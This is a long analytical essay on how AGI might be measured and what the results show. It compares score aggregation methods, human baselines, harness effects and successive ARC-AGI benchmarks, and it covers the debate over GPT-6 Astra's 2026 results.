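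Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median on one or more of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real-world situations. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want to scrutinize it further, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

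Few people are likely to be above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be. If every pair correlated at 0.5, roughly what psychologists find between human tests, it would be about one person in 11. The other ten would fall into the first group, with "significant cognitive weaknesses". A system that is slightly below the median on two faculties is therefore not obviously less general than an ordinary person.

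### A fixed standard instead of a sample

Hendrycks and colleagues use a "well-educated adult" as their standard but didn't test a sample of such adults. Their scale is *criterion-referenced*, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out, meaning that 100% stands for a defined level of performance and not for a position in a population. They set that level separately for each ability:

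- For science, a system needs the top grade in two of three subjects on American Advanced Placement exams, which school pupils take after university-level courses. About 80% of test-takers or more usually do worse than that grade.
- For theory of mind, it has to match published human accuracy on two benchmarks (87.5% and 85.4%).
- For fluency, it has to produce at least as many ideas in a minute as a typical well-educated adult.
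- For induction, it takes Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of finding the rule in a pattern, once in words and once in pictures. Each version earns 2% at the 90th human percentile or above, 1% from the 50th to the 90th, and nothing below that.

These levels aren't equally demanding. A typical educated adult would pass the fluency tests, but about nine in ten of the people whose scores set the percentiles would lose marks on induction. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100% describes someone "highly proficient" across all the dimensions, which not every graduate is. We don't know what graduates would score. If they averaged 80%, a system scoring 57% would be 23 points behind them rather than 43.

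Scores against human norms are easier to interpret, but only for the abilities the test measures. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compared older models with the norms for the WAIS-IV, a standard intelligence test for adults. GPT-4 Turbo scored 150 for working memory, on a scale where the average is 100, which is higher than 99.9% of people. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the original GPT-4 2 points out of 10 for working memory. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the original GPT-4 got full marks for holding text in mind and lost all eight points on sounds, images and combinations of the two.

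### The AGI Scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Each dimension is worth up to 10 points, and the AGI Score is their sum.

| Dimension | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 gained or lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Knowledge | 8 | 9 | Lost 1 of 2 for culture |
| Reading and Writing | 6 | 10 | Full marks |
| Mathematical Ability | 4 | 10 | Full marks |
| On-the-Spot Reasoning | 0 | 7 | 2 of 4 for induction, 0 of 1 for adapting to changed rules |
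| Working Memory | 2 | 4 | 2 of 2 for text, 1 of 4 for images, 0 of 2 for sound |
| Long-Term Memory Storage | 0 | 0 | No points |
| Long-Term Memory Retrieval | 4 | 4 | 4 of 6 for fluency, 0 of 4 for avoiding invented facts |
| Visual Processing | 0 | 4 | 2 of 4 for perception, 2 of 3 for generating images and video |
| Auditory Processing | 0 | 6 | 4 of 4 for transcribing speech, 0 of 2 for rhythm and music |
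| Speed | 3 | 3 | Fast at reading, writing and arithmetic only |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

At least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from handling images and sound: 4 for visual processing, 6 for auditory processing and 2 for working memory. GPT-4 got no points on these tasks. Another 10 points came from mathematics, reading and writing. The higher score therefore reflects new kinds of input and output as well as better reasoning.

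A person assigns these scores by hand, using the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, give examples and name some benchmarks. They usually treat passing a benchmark as necessary but not sufficient. Where a pass is sufficient, the grader still has to check that the system hasn't memorised the answers, for instance by rewording the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different totals, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

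Most points are all or nothing, which makes the total less precise than it looks. A system proficient at any one to four of the five perception tasks gets 2 points, and it must be proficient at all five to get 4. If a system's true accuracy on a theory of mind benchmark is exactly at the threshold, it will pass on about half of its attempts, so its total could change by 2 points from one attempt to the next.

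Nobody appears to have published an AGI Score for any model after GPT-5. In August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present their definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November 2026, still used GPT-5's results to represent leading models. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) discusses GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which is a different measure. The weaknesses in the table may or may not still apply to current systems.

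### How an untested dimension can raise the total

GPT-5's ten results, as percentages of the maximum, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their average is 57%.

Now suppose nobody had written a test of long-term memory storage. The sum would still be 570, but testers would divide it by nine and report 63.3%. The system's score would be more than 6 points higher because of a coverage gap, without any change in what it can do.

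Leaving out a dimension changes the average by (average − missing score) / (number of dimensions − 1). Here that is (57 − 0) / 9, or 6.3 points. If the missing dimension had been mathematics instead, the average would have dropped to 52.2%. A coverage gap therefore inflates the average only if the system would score below its own average on the missing dimension. Testers can't know this without a test, but they can give a range. With storage untested, the average over all ten dimensions must be between 57% (if the system would score 0 on storage) and 67% (if it would score 100).

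The range of possible overall scores gets very wide when several tests are missing. DeepMind's contest covered five of its ten faculties because those five lacked good tests. If a system averaged 80% on the other five, its average over all ten could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

### Averages that penalise weak dimensions

An ordinary average lets a strength make up for any weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that real abilities don't work this way. Reasoning depends on working memory, for example, and the weakest part of an engineered system often limits the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues also liken a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its worst components, but they calculate their overall score by adding up the component scores.

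Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a *generalised mean*. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary (arithmetic) average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

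Choosing one value of p would be arbitrary, so Fourati calculates the mean for every value from −1 to 1 and averages the results. He calls this the area under the curve and treats it as a measure of *coherence*, meaning that a system is at least adequate at everything. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (He starts from an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published figure.)

He also replaces every zero with a tiny positive number so that a single zero doesn't make the whole result zero. This is why he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, when the exact value is 0. The table shows how much one score near zero affects the stricter measures. It uses GPT-5's published results and changes only the score for long-term memory storage.

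| Measure | Storage at 0% | Storage at 1% | Storage untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 57% | 57% | 63% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 39% | 58% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 9% | 53% |
| Average from p = −1 to p = 1 | 22% | 36% | 58% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 1% | 30% |

Fourati's coherence measure rises by 14 points if storage improves from 0% to 1%, a difference that few tests could detect and no user would notice. Because the measure penalizes weaknesses, leaving one untested also distorts it more than the arithmetic mean. Dropping the storage test adds 6 points to the mean but 36 to the coherence measure.

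His second example has the same problem. He applied the measure to 17 benchmarks that Google had used to present Gemini 3 Pro, and the model scored 67%. None of these benchmarks tests whether a system remembers anything in a new session, and GPT-5's result on that ability lowered its score to 24% on the other list. Fourati acknowledges that a score describes only the benchmarks used to calculate it, and that no percentage means "progress toward AGI" unless the tests cover every essential ability.

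On the 17 benchmarks, the choice of mean can change which system scores higher. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58% against 57%), but a lower geometric mean (40% against 42%) and a lower harmonic mean (11% against 17%). Claude's lead on the geometric mean comes from a test of understanding computer screens, where it scored 36.2% and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5%. The largest part of its lead on the harmonic mean comes from very hard mathematics problems, where it scored 1.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0%.

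As evidence for his measure, Fourati points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to the 24% his measure gives the model than to the arithmetic mean of 58%. This is weak support, because a model's percentage on a benchmark depends on how hard the designers made the questions. On an easier set of puzzles, GPT-5's scores would have been closer to the arithmetic mean.

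A more basic problem is that a strict mean treats every dimension as essential. A person born deaf would presumably score zero on auditory processing on this list, which would make their geometric mean zero, but few people would say they lack general intelligence. A zero for long-term memory storage seems much more serious, because it prevents a system from building on its own experience. Whether other abilities should make up for a weakness therefore depends on which ability is weak, and an average that uses a single exponent for all ten can't account for that.

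### Weights and scoring rules

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their equal weights as one of many reasonable choices. Modest changes to the weights have little effect on GPT-5's average. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage would lower it from 57% to 52%. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* regrouped the same results into fluid abilities (reasoning, working memory and speed) and crystallised ones (knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and long-term memory), and left out vision and hearing. GPT-5 scored 47% on the fluid abilities and 66% on the crystallised ones, and its combined result was about 54% of the paper's human reference value.

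Scores differ more when researchers disagree about what belongs in the total. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also bases a generality score on CHC theory, but uses only five domains and grades each one 0, 0.5 or 1. Four are cognitive (quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning) and the fifth is sensorimotor ability. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives half the weight to the cognitive domains together and half to the sensorimotor domain. A chatbot with full marks on the four cognitive domains and none for sensorimotor ability would get 0.5 under that rule, but 0.8 if all five domains had equal weight. The heavier sensorimotor weighting reflects a view that thinking depends on perception and action, so the choice of weights depends on a theory of intelligence as well as a preference about reporting.

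Scoring rules for individual tests can also change how systems rank before anyone combines the results. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) ranked the same models under nine ways of scoring multiple-choice answers. GPT-5 stayed in the top three under all nine, but GPT-5.2 ranged from 6th to 14th.

Burnell and colleagues want testers to report how uncertain each result is. The sources of uncertainty they mention include poor or repetitive tasks, tests that don't isolate the intended faculty, and the randomness of AI systems, whose results can vary widely when they repeat a task. Running a test 20 times reduces the uncertainty from randomness, but a badly designed test can produce the same wrong result every time, so a narrow margin of error doesn't show that the test measures the right ability.

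### Item response theory

The simplest way to score a faculty is to combine the results of its tests directly. Burnell and colleagues suggest that *item response theory* could be more informative. This is a statistical method that estimates ability from which questions someone answered correctly, and not just from how many. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

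This is the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, applied to single questions instead of whole benchmarks. Here θ is the ability of the person or system, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is its discrimination, which corresponds to a benchmark's slope. Another version adds a minimum chance of success to allow for guessing.

As with the index, systems don't all have to answer the same questions. Suppose people's abilities average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and every question has a discrimination of 1.5. System A gets 80% on easy questions with a difficulty of −1, and system B gets 50% on hard questions with a difficulty of 1. Solving the equation gives A an ability of about −0.1 and B an ability of 1. A is therefore at about the 47th percentile of people and B at about the 84th, although A answered a larger share of its questions correctly.

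The theory also shows how precise an estimate is. Each question contributes a²P(1 − P) units of information, and the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total. With 20 questions that exactly match a system's ability, the standard error is about 0.3, which would place an average system somewhere between the 28th and 72nd percentiles. If the test is saturated and the same 20 questions are 3 points too easy for a system, the standard error is about 1.4, and the system could be anywhere from roughly the 58th percentile to the top.

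These benefits depend on people and machines finding the same questions hard. If a language model fails at counting letters but correctly answers graduate-level chemistry questions, no single value of θ describes it well. The usual version of the method also assumes that one ability explains all the answers in a set, so it needs tests that isolate each faculty and can't separate the faculties in a mixed test.

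Before relying on a percentile from such a model, testers would need to check whether the model, which was fitted to people's answers, also predicts the AI system's answers. Large prediction errors would suggest that the system doesn't have more or less of the human ability in any simple sense.

### Whether tools count as part of the system

A score also depends on what testers count as the system. Burnell and colleagues prefer to include its built-in tools, both for practical reasons and because the human brain also has connected parts with different functions. The harness then affects the result, sometimes greatly. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.

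Hendrycks and colleagues decide task by task whether to allow web search, because it can turn a test of memory into a test of searching. They allow it for questions about current affairs, presumably because no model can learn about last week's events in training. They forbid it for tests of common sense and tests of whether a model invents facts.

This choice can change the total score by several points. GPT-5 got 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts. If web search had been allowed and had completely fixed the problem, its total would have been 61%. The choice is harder for long-term memory storage. The rules require a new session and forbid external tools, such as web search, but an assistant might automatically save notes about each conversation and read them at the start of the next. A grader who considers the notes an external tool would disable them and might award nothing, while one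 who considers them part of the system might award up to 10 points.

Both graders would be right. Someone deciding whether to use the assistant wants to know whether it will remember their instructions next week, which depends partly on the notes. A researcher who wants to know whether the model itself can learn from experience has to switch the notes off. Reporting both results would serve both people, and the difference between the results would show how much the notes contribute.

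### One number or ten

The main argument for a single score is that it lets readers compare systems. If one system is ahead on six dimensions and another on four, a profile doesn't show which is closer to AGI, and readers will weigh the dimensions without saying how. A published total makes the weights visible, so others can object to them. It also makes it harder for companies to report only the dimensions on which their system does well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts this as a strength of the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, because psychologists fixed the structure of abilities in advance and nobody can quietly narrow it after seeing a system's results. It adds that people made separate choices for AI about how to adapt the tests, set the weights and certify the results, so the long history of CHC theory doesn't justify those choices.

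The main argument against a single score is that very different systems can get the same one. A system with 57% on every dimension would have the same AGI Score as GPT-5, but it would be much worse at mathematics and could remember a good part of what a user told it last week. An accountant might prefer GPT-5, while someone who wants an assistant for a year-long project would probably prefer the other system. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the profile along with the total. Fourati agrees that no single score, including his own, is enough.

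Burnell and colleagues propose only a profile. Their standard for matching human performance applies to each faculty separately, so they don't need weights or a formula for combining faculties. But they still have to combine several tests into one score for each faculty, which also hides differences. For example, a system at the 60th percentile for executive functions might plan well but be unable to abandon a bad plan.

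A single score is useful for tracking progress on a fixed list of dimensions, as long as the tests and the rules on tool use stay the same. A claim that a system has reached AGI needs a profile, because the claim covers every dimension and an average can rise while one dimension stays at zero. Testers should list the untested dimensions next to whichever result they publish, and leave them blank instead of dropping them from the calculation.

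## Revising the plan when systems solve the tests

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions, and 99.9% when it could keep its private reasoning from one move to the next. Once models solve a test, its designers have to write a harder one, look for a different ability to test, or rethink their list of abilities. The ARC-AGI series is an example of revising a test, and Google DeepMind's work since 2023 is an example of revising the list.

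### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

The ARC series began with a definition. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy it with training data or built-in knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks. His formula averages the following quantity over every task in the range:

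value of the skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

- *Value* combines the level of skill that counts as success with how much we care about the task.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that the system can get neither from its initial state nor from the simplest program that does perfectly in training.
- *Priors* are the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
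- *Experience* is the relevant information that the system receives in training and didn't already have, again as a share of the solution.

The full version also weights each possible course of training by its probability, so a system that learns the task only some of the time gets less credit.

Suppose two systems learn to play a new game equally well. System A starts with 10% of the solution, gets 30% from experience and works out the remaining 60%, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. System B starts with 50%, gets 30% from experience and works out the remaining 20%, so it scores 0.2 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.25. By this measure, A is six times as intelligent as B on this task. A system that started with the whole solution would score zero.

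Nobody can calculate these values exactly, because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and no general method can find that program. The result also depends on which tasks are in the range. Chollet thinks even human intelligence isn't universal. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points but bad at finding the longest. He chose tasks that people can learn because he wanted to measure human-like intelligence.

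### Two versions made of coloured grids

Chollet's first benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles. Each shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. The test-taker has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result exactly within three attempts.

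The puzzles use no words or pictures of real things. They assume only what psychologists call *core knowledge*, which people seem to have from infancy, such as the expectation that objects persist, a sense of small numbers and some basic geometry. This keeps prior knowledge similar for people and machines, and giving only a few examples per puzzle limits experience.

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Over the next few years developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, but the best score rose only to about 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The best score in the 2024 contest was 55.5%. That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation.

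The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the benchmarks and contests, writes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to identify precisely when leading models became capable of fluid reasoning. "Only" is too strong, since OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1, had already made large gains on competition mathematics. But the jump in ARC-AGI-1 scores after a long plateau does suggest that reasoning models could do something that larger models without reasoning couldn't.

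ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, keeping the grids but requiring more steps of reasoning. A puzzle might require applying several rules in sequence or working out what symbols mean from the examples. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for version 1. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that language models without reasoning scored 0% and public reasoning systems scored below 10%, while at least two people had solved each puzzle.

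The winning entry in that year's contest scored 24%, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025*. Commercial models with far more computing power did better, with Gemini 3 Deep Think reaching 84.6%. In the 2026 contest, four teams passed 85% and the best scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes one entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four graphics cards for twelve hours.

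Some of this progress may have come from training on similar puzzles. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3, while reasoning about a puzzle, correctly matched numbers to the colours ARC uses for them, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show that Gemini had seen the private puzzles. ARC Prize suspects a subtler problem, in which a developer generates millions of similar puzzles, checks the answers automatically and trains the model on the correct reasoning until the private puzzles are no longer very new to it.

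ARC Prize was already working on version 3 before these high scores. It ran a preview contest in July 2025, when version 2 was still very hard for AI. Chollet had criticized his own format in 2019 as too closed, because solving real problems usually means trying something and learning from the result. He suggested letting test-takers ask for more examples and measuring how much feedback they needed.

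### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. Each game has several levels that build on one another. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

ARC Prize wants the games to test four components of what it calls agentic intelligence. One game is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player might first press each key to see what it does (*exploration*), then work out how the patrols move (*modelling*). They also have to realise that they need to reach a particular place (*goal-setting*), then find a safe route and change it if a patrol does something unexpected (*planning and execution*). The score doesn't separate these components, so a failure could come from any of them, as with the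 coffee test. Testers can look for the cause by replaying the moves and reading the model's notes.

The designers tried to make every game new. As one check, they asked whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, which would mean the games were probably too similar. They also made only 25 of the 135 games public. The private ones are harder and mostly work differently, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with earlier versions.

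Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two completed every level. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all.

Each level has a human baseline, which is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An AI's score on the level is that baseline divided by the AI's own number of actions, squared. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels carry more weight, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline.

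Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each. An AI completes the first two in 10 actions each and the next two in 20 each, but fails the fifth. Its level scores are 100%, 100%, 25%, 25% and 0%. The levels have weights of 1 to 5, so its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0) / 15, or about 32%. If the score were simply the share of levels completed, it would be 80%.

This makes 100% a demanding standard. If five of the ten testers complete a level, the baseline is the third-best result, and the five who don't finish have no effect on it. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

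### From below 1% to nearly 100%

The table shows results on ARC-AGI-3. The standard harness shows a model its visible notes from earlier turns. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories to fit the context window.

| Results from | Model | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
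| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The spring result comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the July result from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), and the December results from Faisal.

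Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even once they could solve the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this was wrong. With the adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. It kept track of objects, rules and plans in a compact notation it made up for each game. ARC Prize now thinks once a leading model understands a game, it plays about as efficiently as a person.

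#### One model with two scores

OpenAI had already found in July that the standard harness was lowering its models' scores. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and cut off the oldest moves when the history got too long. This left the model with a record of its moves and a few brief notes, but often without the reasons for those moves, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old history instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

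Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort barely matters with the adapter but matters a lot with the standard harness, perhaps because a model that reasons longer can work out more of the game again on each turn. Strangely, turning reasoning off works better than setting it to low, possibly because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

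The adapter score measures how well Astra learns a new game when it can remember its own thinking, while the standard score also depends on whether it writes down everything it will need later. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for relying on the higher score, but retained reasoning can't fully explain that score. The model itself must also have improved a great deal, because GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help in OpenAI's experiment and reached only 38.3%, on easier games than the private ones Astra played.

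The adapter's retained reasoning and condensed history aren't specific to these games, so it is very different from a harness designed for ARC-AGI-3. Researchers at Duke University built such a harness after studying three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another game. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games with a harness that makes models write each game's rules as a program. When a game scored below 80, they replayed it with another model or setting and kept the better result, so their figure isn't comparable with Astra's either.

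ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. It sees the standard harness as the fairer way to compare companies. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, which no model in the table has done.

#### Why ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's 99.9% a major milestone but not AGI, though some people took it as proof of AGI. ARC Prize points out that it said at launch that solving the benchmark wouldn't prove AGI. Its main reason is that the games are narrow. Each has fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most real-world problems. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Solving a set of 135 grid games can't show that a system has this ability, although failing to solve them can show that it doesn't.

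After Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The new version will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones.

### Google DeepMind's changing plan

Google DeepMind started with a scale and added the dimensions later. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, who included Shane Legg, classified AI systems by performance and generality. This is a shortened version of their grid, with their examples from 2023:

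| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Dall-E 2, an image generator | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
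| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet |

The grid shows that Deep Blue and ChatGPT were advanced in different ways. It also lets people ask what level a system has reached instead of whether it is an AGI. But it has only two categories of generality, narrow and general, and doesn't specify which tasks a general system has to do. A system that was excellent at half of all cognitive tasks and hopeless at the rest would be hard to place.

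Morris and colleagues argued that an AGI benchmark would have to be "living", with a procedure for proposing and agreeing on new tasks, because nobody could list every task a general system should be able to do. They didn't supply such a benchmark, but they described how to interpret its results. A system that passed most of the tasks at some level, including the newly added ones, could be assumed to have that level of generality for practical purposes. It might still fail some tasks, but only ones too unusual to matter much.

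The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues, which Legg also co-authored, replaces the grid's general category with ten faculties and requires a result for each. It keeps the 50th and 99th percentiles as reference points. The earlier paper had described metacognition as a prerequisite for generality without saying how to measure it, and the new framework develops that idea.

This revision was needed whether or not systems had solved any tests, because the levels were of little use for measurement until someone decided which abilities to test. Burnell and colleagues expect to revise their own list as researchers learn which abilities matter for machines and find new ones. If performance on one of the faculties did not predict real-world performance, that would be a good reason to remove it, even if every system did badly on it.

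### Whether revision moves the goalposts

People often complain that whenever a machine passes a test of intelligence, critics decide that the test didn't require intelligence. Chollet quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who described a "chorus of critics" saying "that's not thinking" each time a computer learned to do something new, such as playing good checkers. If every success leads to a harder test, no result could ever count as AGI.

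Chollet replies that this confuses a skill with the process of acquiring it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning, and can probably learn many other things. A chess program may owe its skill to the intelligence of its programmers.

The reply is convincing for chess but weaker for ARC-AGI-3, because Chollet allows one exception. Skill at a task can demonstrate intelligence if the task is to learn new skills across a broad range of tasks. ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of learning, and Astra hadn't seen the private games. Astra's critics can't fairly say that it only has a fixed skill, so they have to argue, as ARC Prize does, that the range of games is too narrow.

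Whether that argument moves the goalposts depends partly on what ARC Prize said beforehand. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported at the launch that the new test would give warning of "true" AGI, so readers who remember the headline could reasonably feel that the standard has changed. But the article attributes a weaker claim to Chollet, that rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, and ARC Prize still says this about Astra. Chollet had also warned in 2019 that solving the first version might not mean what he hoped, because unintelligent shortcuts could exist.

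The other argument for revising the plan is that a solved test shows which ability it left out. The best evidence for this would be a system that passes the old test but fails the new one, while people pass both. Results from early 2026 seemed to fit this pattern. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, while a related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. These scores suggested that models could reason about a fixed puzzle but couldn't explore or set their own goals.

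OpenAI's experiment makes that conclusion less certain. If keeping a model's reasoning can triple its score, some of the gap came from the test conditions and not from a missing ability. Those conditions probably don't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the average human tester even with its reasoning retained. Still, testers who find a new weakness should check that it persists in normal use before they list it as a missing ability.

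A low score on a new version is also a poor guide to how far away AGI is, because ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and would keep finding them until none were left. How long each version lasts is more informative. Version 1 lasted about five years and version 2 about one, while leading models with an adapter nearly solved version 3 in six months. These times don't measure progress towards AGI directly, because developers have become better at targeting these benchmarks, but they suggest that gaps of this kind are getting harder to find and quicker to close.

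ARC-AGI-4 could change the benchmark more seriously than earlier versions did. Ordinary people have been able to solve the tasks so far, but if the new version requires inventions that most people couldn't come up with, failing it wouldn't show that a system falls short of ordinary human intelligence. ARC Prize could avoid this by testing small inventions that untrained people do make, such as finding a new use for a tool. Otherwise, the test would still measure something valuable, but it would set a higher bar for AGI than ARC Prize's own definition does.

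### Comparing results across revisions

Scores from different versions of ARC-AGI don't belong on the same graph. The winning contest score fell from over 50% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 to 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, even though AI had improved. ARC-AGI-3 scores measure efficiency instead of the share of puzzles solved.

Testers can link the old and new versions of a test by running the same systems on both, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does for whole benchmarks. But this works only if some systems get intermediate scores on both versions. In March 2026, the leading models scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-1 and under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so their scores couldn't link the two. ARC-AGI-2 can help link them if testers run enough models on it before they abandon it.

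Changes in test conditions cause the same problem within a single version. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78% and Astra's 62.7% both come from the standard harness, so the difference mostly reflects the models. Comparing 7.78% with the 99.9% scored using the adapter would also count the adapter's effect as model progress.

Changing the list of dimensions affects every earlier total. If Hendrycks and colleagues added an eleventh dimension on which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero, and weighted all eleven equally, GPT-5's AGI Score would fall from 57% to about 52% and GPT-4's from 27% to about 25%, even though neither model had changed. Someone who compared a new model's score on eleven dimensions with GPT-5's published 57% would underestimate the progress.

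Profiles are easier to revise, because adding a dimension leaves the other ten results unchanged. Two profiles may still not be comparable if they use different human baselines. *Levels of AGI* (2023) compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill, while the 2026 framework uses a broader sample of adults. A chess program that beats 60% of all adults might lose to most people who play regularly, so it could be above the median in the 2026 framework but not "competent" in *Levels of AGI*. To keep scores comparable, testers need to publish the version, harness and human sample with each one, and retest a few older systems whenever any of these three changes.

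## Rival proposals applied to the same system

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within three days two prominent executives had linked it to the arrival of AGI. Their supporters and critics relied on much the same public results but disagreed about whether the model was an AGI, largely because they used different tests.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication. He thought people might look back on the Astra model as the start of AGI, and he particularly emphasized its ability to operate a computer.

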